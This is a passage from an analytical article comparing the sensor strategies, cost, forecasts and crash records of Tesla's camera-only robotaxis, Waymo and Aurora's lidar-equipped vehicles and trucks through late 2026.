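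Averaging the sensors' readings works less well when they disagree about whether anything is there, because an average of "obstacle" and "clear road" is no use to a driver. With the coarse radar in Tesla's older cars, software that always trusted the radar would brake for overhead signs, while software that always trusted the camera would gain nothing from having radar. Miller describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit the sides of white trailers that their vision systems had failed to detect against a bright sky. He uses them as evidence against relying on vision, but those cars also had radar, and it did not prevent the crashes.

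Aurora tries to avoid this choice by combining the data earlier. Its main perception software uses lidar, radar and cameras together to identify vehicles, pedestrians and other familiar objects. For each object, a neural network uses the raw data around it from every sensor to keep correcting the estimates of its position, speed and orientation. When dust obscures the cameras, the system gives more weight to radar. The truck also slows down, and pulls over if visibility gets bad enough.

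Another layer, which Aurora calls the Remainder Explainer, examines sensor data that the main software cannot classify. It determines whether there is a solid object, then uses the object's size, movement and likely material to score how important it is to avoid. Aurora uses this layer to handle cases like Karpathy's plastic bag. The truck can drive over a tumbleweed if it has no room to change lanes, but should steer around a cinder block. Near El Paso, the software detected a burnt-out trailer partly blocking the lane, a kind of object it had never encountered in training, and the truck went around it.

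Aurora's design is a good answer to Musk in principle, but the company gives examples of its successes and no error rates. A network that relies on the wrong sensor could still make things worse. Even Electrek, which criticizes Musk, concedes that badly combined data adds noise. Tesla has a smaller version of the same problem, because its eight cameras have overlapping views and low sun may blind only one of them.

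### When a second sensor helps most

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one object in 1,000. If their failures are independent, a vehicle that can brake when either system detects an object will miss only one in a million. But some conditions impair both systems, and the table shows how quickly these shared failures reduce the benefit of having two.

| Share of the camera's misses that lidar also misses | Objects missed by both, per million |
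|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent failures) | 1 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

If lidar also misses 10% of the objects the camera misses, the two together miss 100 times as many objects as they would if their failures were independent, but a tenth as many as the camera alone. Lidar helps a great deal in darkness and glare. Heavy rain, snow and fog impair both cameras and lidar, so radar is the more useful addition in those conditions, as Musk argued in 2018.

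Sensors can also fail together because they share a computer or a piece of software. Combining raw data in one network makes good use of every sensor, but a mistake in that network can affect them all. Aurora trains its system to cope with losing sensors, and its trucks carry a backup computer that can take them to a safe place to stop. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, keeps the sensors more separate in its robotaxi design. According to Miller, one subsystem can drive using only cameras and another using only lidar and radar.

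If either sensor can trigger the brakes and each produces one false alarm every 1,000 miles, the vehicle may brake for nothing twice in that distance. Requiring both to agree would remove most of the false alarms, but then a miss by either one would be enough to cause a crash. Musk is right that engineers have to settle this trade-off, but it is a weak reason to drop a sensor instead of combining them carefully.

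### Lidar has become much cheaper

Musk's objection to the cost of lidar was strong when he made it. Miller puts the price of an early Velodyne lidar at $75,000 in 2007, and estimates that by 2019 a Waymo car might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, against perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. By 2020 Velodyne's automotive lidars cost around $500 at production volumes, though these were a different product from the big spinning unit of 2007. Industry projections for 2030 put a full set of sensors, including several lidars, at $2,000 to $3,000 a car.

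Waymo says its sixth-generation vehicles have benefited from lower lidar prices, partly because more consumer cars now use lidar. They also need fewer than half as many cameras as the previous generation. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reported that Waymo was close to a total cost of about $60,000 per car, including all its equipment, and put Tesla's remaining cost advantage at roughly $20,000. That difference would be 10 cents a mile over 200,000 miles of paid rides.

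Urmson's rule about what a business can afford leads to different conclusions for Aurora and Tesla. Aurora can recover the cost of a lidar over years of freight. Tesla sells cars to the public, so it would have to put lidar in every car before knowing which ones would earn anything from it. Even a $2,000 set of sensors would cost $2 billion a year on a million cars, and many of their owners would never pay for self-driving.

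### Dust storms, dark streets and grey kittens

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued for using multiple sensors in a talk that Electrek covered in August 2026. In one example, lidar clearly showed a pedestrian beside a road in a Phoenix dust storm, while the camera image showed almost nothing. Other examples showed people climbing over a concrete barrier at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. He also described a Waymo that caught a tree branch on one of its sensors and used the others to drive back to the depot. At another event that year, covered in Sequoia's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), he described a car that detected a pedestrian behind a bus from laser light reflected off their feet.

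Dolgov agreed that cameras were a reasonable choice for driver assistance, or for a car that only had to match a human. But he said that for a car meant to be much safer than a person, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort, so an approach that improves quickly at first may stall before it is good enough. This is very similar to Musk's argument about a local maximum, but Dolgov applies it to cameras. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes his argument at length and also reports his acknowledgment that more sensors add complexity.

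The examples show that lidar can detect things a camera misses. However, Waymo selected them, and they do not establish how often such cases lead to crashes. In a dust storm, a camera-only car could slow down or stop, as a sensible driver would, which would delay the trip without hurting anyone. A camera-only car could also be safer than a human driver without seeing better than one, because it never gets drunk, tired or distracted.

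Waymo wrote in August 2026 that more than 200 million driverless miles had made the need for several sensors clear. Those miles are strong evidence that its combination works, and that lidar did not trap it at Musk's local maximum. They don't show how cameras alone would have done, because the cars also carried radar and lidar. Sebastian Thrun, who ran Google's project before Urmson, said that taking the radars and lasers off a Waymo would make it less safe. That is very likely true, but Waymo's software learned to drive with them, so a fairer comparison would be with a system trained on cameras alone from the start.

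Direct measurements offer some support for Musk. In 2019 researchers at Cornell University used two cheap cameras behind a windscreen to produce three-dimensional data almost as precise as lidar's, according to Morris. But with two cameras a fixed distance apart, the error grows with the square of the range, so a pair that is 0.3 metres out at 50 metres would be about 24 metres out at 450. Software can use other cues to reduce this error, but the Cornell result is more encouraging for city cars than for trucks on a highway.

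Musk gave some evidence for the case for lidar in October 2026. Tesla had just extended its Austin robotaxi service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and he said the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that lidar works as well at midnight as at noon. The service had taken requests until midnight when it launched in June 2025, with employees in the cars.

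According to Musk, Tesla's robotaxis are off the road at hours when people want rides because small animals are hard to detect in the dark. Lidar would make detecting them easier, though a small animal far away reflects very little light. Human drivers hit cats too, and Tesla may yet solve the problem with software.

Some people with experience of both approaches still favour Tesla's. In *Tesla or Waymo?* (2025), a Business Insider article, Kyle Vogt, who until 2023 ran Cruise, a robotaxi company that used lidar, called cameras the "right technical bet, long-term", although he thought Tesla had imposed crazy constraints on its engineers. He doubted that every future car would have bulky sensors on its roof, or that anyone could keep a detailed map of the whole planet up to date. Karpathy, who had left Tesla in 2022, said that Tesla had a software problem and Waymo a hardware problem, and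 expected Tesla to be ahead in scale in ten years.

James Philbin, head of autonomy at the carmaker Rivian, said in the same article that cameras alone were not enough "right now", particularly in a snowstorm. Vogt's support matters because he had built a rival system with lidar. But he was making a long-term bet, and Urmson had already agreed in 2019 that lidar would eventually become unnecessary.

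## How have their predictions turned out?

In 2019, Urmson gave no date for when a car could do without lidar. Musk has given many dates for driverless Teslas and missed nearly all of them, some by years. Urmson's company has also been late, though by less, and has not yet started the ride-hailing service it had planned for 2024.

### Musk's dates

In 2016 Musk said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to Times Square in New York, drop off its passenger and park. Nobody would have to touch anything, even to charge the car. CleanTechnica's *Former Google Self-Driving Chief Trolls Tesla Hard* (2021) quotes him as feeling "pretty good about this goal". The table compares that promise and four later ones with what happened.

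| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
| 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020, and about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in Austin by June 2025 | The service opened that month with a safety monitor in each car |
| October 2025 | By the end of 2025, no safety drivers in large parts of Austin and robotaxi tests in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | Tesla had barely begun removing monitors, and was in six areas in October 2026 |
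| April 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars, "probably in the fourth quarter" | In October Tesla moved the date to the second quarter of 2027 |

Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was the furthest off. He expected to reach that number with cars that people already owned, so Tesla would hardly have to build anything. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that a million robotaxis is now a target in Musk's $1 trillion pay package. In December 2026, Tesla had about 1,300, or 0.13% of the target.

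Musk came closest with Austin. Fortune (2025) reported that he had promised unsupervised driving there by June 2025. Tesla opened the service that month with about a dozen cars, but monitors still supervised them, and Tesla's own safety report counts miles without monitors only from 22 January 2026. That made Musk about seven months late, a much shorter delay than for his earlier predictions.

Musk's later targets slipped as well, including the two he set for the end of 2025, which Parameter reported. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data, and that in April he prefaced his fourth-quarter date with "I'm just guessing here". Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, said in October that the company was also trying to deliver the first Cybercabs to private customers by the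 end of 2026.

Musk's predicted dates for self-driving have been almost useless for planning. But he was right that a car without lidar could carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, which many of his competitors doubted.

### "It's just not going to happen"

Urmson made his best-known remark about Tesla in April 2021, when Ira Boudway interviewed him for a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Aurora. The profile, *Aurora’s Plan to Catch Waymo in Robot Trucks, Then Taxis*, ran in print as *In Hot Pursuit* (Boudway, 2021). Urmson was talking about a future competitor, because Aurora had just taken over Uber's self-driving unit and, as part of the deal, gained the right to supply robotaxis to Uber's ride-hailing network.

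Boudway brought up Musk's claim that Tesla owners would one day be able to use their cars as robotaxis when they did not need them. "It's just not going to happen," Urmson said. He called Tesla's work technically very impressive but said "we were doing better in 2010", when he was at Google.

Other outlets soon exaggerated the remark. In *Aurora CEO Impressed With Tesla FSD, But Says Aurora Is Way Ahead*, Loveday (2021) took "we" to mean Aurora, which did not exist in 2010, and reported that Urmson did not believe robotaxis would become a reality at all. Urmson can't have meant that, because in the same interview he described his own plans for robotaxis. Toyota would build the cars, and Aurora would start with the easiest and most profitable Uber trips, such as 25 miles mostly by highway in light traffic.

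That leaves two different claims about Tesla:

- **Privately owned Teslas will work as robotaxis.** This is what Urmson rejected, and it had not happened by December 2026. Tesla now plans to let owners add their cars to its managed fleet in 2027.
- **Tesla will run a driverless service of some kind.** It has done so since January 2026. Anyone who took Urmson to be ruling this out would have to say he was wrong.

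Urmson's first claim looks right so far, but he gave no date, so Tesla could still prove him wrong. That will be harder with the cars he was talking about. Every Tesla on the road in April 2021 had the HW3 computer or an older one. According to a shareholder question that Tesla skipped in October, which Lambert quotes, Tesla had acknowledged that HW3 cars cannot support unsupervised FSD. Unless Tesla replaces those computers, Urmson will have been right about the cars people owned at the time.

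Musk has also moved away from his original plan. In October 2026 he said that Tesla would own the "vast majority" of Cybercabs and sell rides in them, as Hogan reports in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Hogan points out that a taxi service has to handle charging, cleaning and maintenance, which is easier with a dedicated fleet. Waymo also uses a dedicated fleet.

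The second claim is less favorable to Urmson. He doubted Musk because he thought Tesla's technology wasn't good enough, and that would have ruled out a company-run service as well as one that used customers' cars.

### Was Google doing better in 2010?

In October 2010, Google publicly announced its project and said its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles. A person sat at the wheel throughout and occasionally took over. The team had also met a challenge from Google's founders to have the car complete ten routes, each about 100 miles long, on varied Californian roads without any human help.

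Urmson led the technical work, so he knew how well the cars drove. They may well have handled those routes more smoothly than a Tesla would have in 2021. But Google's engineers had driven the roads beforehand to make detailed maps, which included the lanes and traffic lights. The car could find its position by matching its lidar measurements to the map. Tesla was trying to build a system that could drive on almost any road without this preparation, using cameras cheap enough to put in every car it sold.

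Completing a set of chosen routes is also easier than it sounds. If a car needs help once every 100 miles on average, its chance of finishing a 100-mile route without help is e^(−1), or about 37%. A team that can repeat failed runs would therefore complete all ten routes in about 27 attempts on average, even though a car that needs help that often is nowhere near ready to drive alone.

Even if Urmson was right about 2010, that would be weak evidence about Tesla's prospects. Google's cars were better at a narrower task, and the project took another ten years to open a driverless ride-hailing service to the public, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

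### Urmson's own forecasts

Urmson has made fewer dated predictions than Musk, which makes him harder to prove wrong. In April 2021 he told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had a date in mind for Aurora's first trucking product but would not share it. The table includes Aurora's targets as well as his own forecasts.

| Date | Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | His elder son, then 11, will not need a driving licence | At 17 the son had a learner's permit |
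| 2019 | Driverless vehicles will come to cities before trucks drive themselves on freeways | Right about the industry, but Aurora started with trucks |
| 2019 | About 10,000 driverless vehicles within ten years | More than halfway there in the US alone |
| 2021 | Aurora launches driverless trucks in late 2023 | It launched them in spring 2025 |
| 2021 | Aurora launches ride-hailing in 2024 | It had not done so by December 2026 |
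| 2026 | Aurora has 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year | Due within weeks |

Urmson ended the TED talk with the line about his son and presented it as a commitment by his team. By 2021 he was spending his spare time teaching his son to drive.

His two forecasts in the 2019 interview with Lex Fridman have held up better. Waymo's service in Phoenix opened about five years before Aurora's trucking service. His forecast of 10,000 vehicles has until 2029 to come true. Waymo's recall in 2026 covered about 4,000 cars and Tesla has about 1,300 robotaxis, which makes about 5,300 without counting any other company or country.

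Aurora then put trucks first, the opposite of what he had expected. Highway freight also turned out to be difficult to automate, as George (2024) reported in *Why Autonomous Trucks Are Harder Than Everyone Expected*, though it looks easier because a truck spends most of its time on a known route with no pedestrians or junctions. Aurora set its 2023 and 2024 targets while preparing to go public through a $10 billion merger, so investors had reason to take them seriously. It missed the 2023 target by well over a year. As of early April 2025, it was due to start driverless runs between Dallas and Houston later that month, according to Marvin (2025) in *Podcast Replay*, and it launched them that spring.

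Within weeks, an observer was back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks. Aurora maintained that its system did not need one. The Aurora Driver still drove the trucks, but Tesla's software also drove the cars in Austin when employees rode along. If those Tesla rides don't count as driverless, Aurora's runs with an observer don't either.

Aurora's present plans require very fast growth. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) gives its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $2 million and its loss as $270 million. By the end of the year, Aurora wants 200 driverless trucks earning about $80 million a year, at a little over $2 a mile. The fleet would have to drive nearly 40 million miles a year, or about 550 miles per truck every day. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora had driven 440,000 miles in total by June, a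 distance the planned fleet would cover in about four days.

Aurora has customers and a way to build its trucks. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier, has signed a memorandum of understanding for 500 trucks in 2027 and 2028, though a memorandum is usually weaker than an order. Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment to the trucks, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). In October, Aurora forecast that its 2027 revenue would be 150% above its late-2026 rate, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). If Aurora reaches its $80 million rate in late 2026, its 2027 revenue would be about $200 million.

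Urmson's record is better than Musk's, mainly because he missed by less. Aurora's trucks came about a year and a half late, while Musk was still promising in 2026 what he had expected in 2020.

### The three services in late 2026

| | Tesla | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | More than 1,300 (Robotaxi Tracker, 2 December) | About 4,000 (2026 recall) | 200 planned by the end of 2026 |
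| Driverless miles | 10 million "autonomous" miles (Tesla, 2 December) | More than 270 million (Waymo, to June) | 440,000 (Paxton, to June), some with an observer |
| Where they drive | Small zones, mostly in Texas and Florida, largely off highways | City streets, with driverless freeway rides paused in November | Highway freight routes |

Tesla's fleet is hard to count. On 17 November, Texas had 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on its register, but a registered car has not necessarily carried anyone, as IT之家 cautioned in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). By the end of the month, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in the state, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. In one week of September, only 8 Tesla robotaxis were active in Austin, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet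 in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*. Robotaxi Tracker's total relies partly on public sightings, so it could also be quite inaccurate.

Kothari notes that Tesla did not explain whether its 10 million miles include trips with a monitor. Earlier totals suggest that most of the miles were driven without one. Tesla reported 1 million unsupervised miles on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and nearly 2 million by the end of that month. The total grew by about 20% a week, and nine more weeks at that pace would bring it to roughly 10 million.

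Waymo is still much larger than Tesla. Musk declared that there was no contest after Tesla's robotaxis drove further than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo was driving seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). In September, Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla has no driverless service there. Lambert reports that it still needs a safety driver in every car in California because it does not want to give the state the required data.

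Regulators restrict both Tesla and Waymo. The federal government is investigating Tesla's Cybercab because it lacks some equipment that safety rules require. California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November after several of its cars drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

### Crash records

Waymo has the strongest safety record. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026. In February, the reduction was 80% over 127 million miles (Fortune, 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but the reduction is unlikely to be luck, because it barely changed while the mileage more than doubled.

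Tesla's record depends on which crashes one counts. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in about eight months of service in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Employees were in the cars for most of that time. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not judge who was at fault. In July it claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026), but that claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable".

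In October Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report. According to the summary in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the cars had driven 3.1 million miles by 18 October with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is fair, luck is very unlikely to explain this record, since an average driver would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance (e^(−9)) of having no injury crashes. But the police data cover all kinds of roads and drivers, while Tesla chose slow routes. The lack of injuries also doesn't rule out minor collisions, which companies have to report to the government. Motorhead found that these had risen faster than the robotaxis' mileage.

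The result does not show whether Tesla is safer than Waymo. If Tesla's cars were as safe as Waymo's, with 82% fewer injury crashes than Tesla's human benchmark, they would average about 1.6 injury crashes in 3.1 million miles and have a 20% chance of having none. Tesla's record is too short to rule out nearly twice that injury-crash rate.

Aurora has driven even fewer miles. At Tesla's benchmark rate, a human driver would have about 1.3 injury crashes in 440,000 miles, and more than a one-in-four chance of having none. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a clean record there would be even weaker evidence of safety. These figures are little help in estimating either company's rate of fatal crashes, which are too rare to show up over so few miles.

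### Why the records do not isolate lidar

Waymo uses lidar and Tesla does not, but their robotaxis also drive in different places, which alone can produce a large difference in crash rates. Suppose lidar made no difference, and every robotaxi had one injury crash per million miles on quiet streets and three on busy roads. A service that did 90% of its driving on quiet streets would have 1.2 injury crashes per million miles. One that did half its driving there would have 2.0, or two-thirds more.

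Speed matters for the same reason, especially for Aurora's trucks. A loaded truck on a highway has so little in common with a Cybercab on a residential street that comparing their crash rates would reveal almost nothing about their sensors. Remote support also complicates comparisons, because a human who helps a car remotely can prevent a crash that its sensors and software would have caused. Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argued that nobody yet knew how a robotaxi's crash risk compared with a human driver's on an equivalent trip. Comparisons between two robotaxi services have the same problem.

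Austin offers the closest comparison, since both companies carry passengers there among the same drivers and in the same weather. Waymo had driven 6.34 million miles in the city by September 2025. But in October 2026 Tesla's service still closed overnight, and its cars largely kept off highways. Even if both fleets drove the same streets at the same hours, a lower crash rate for Waymo would not show whether the cause was its lidar, radar, detailed maps or different software.
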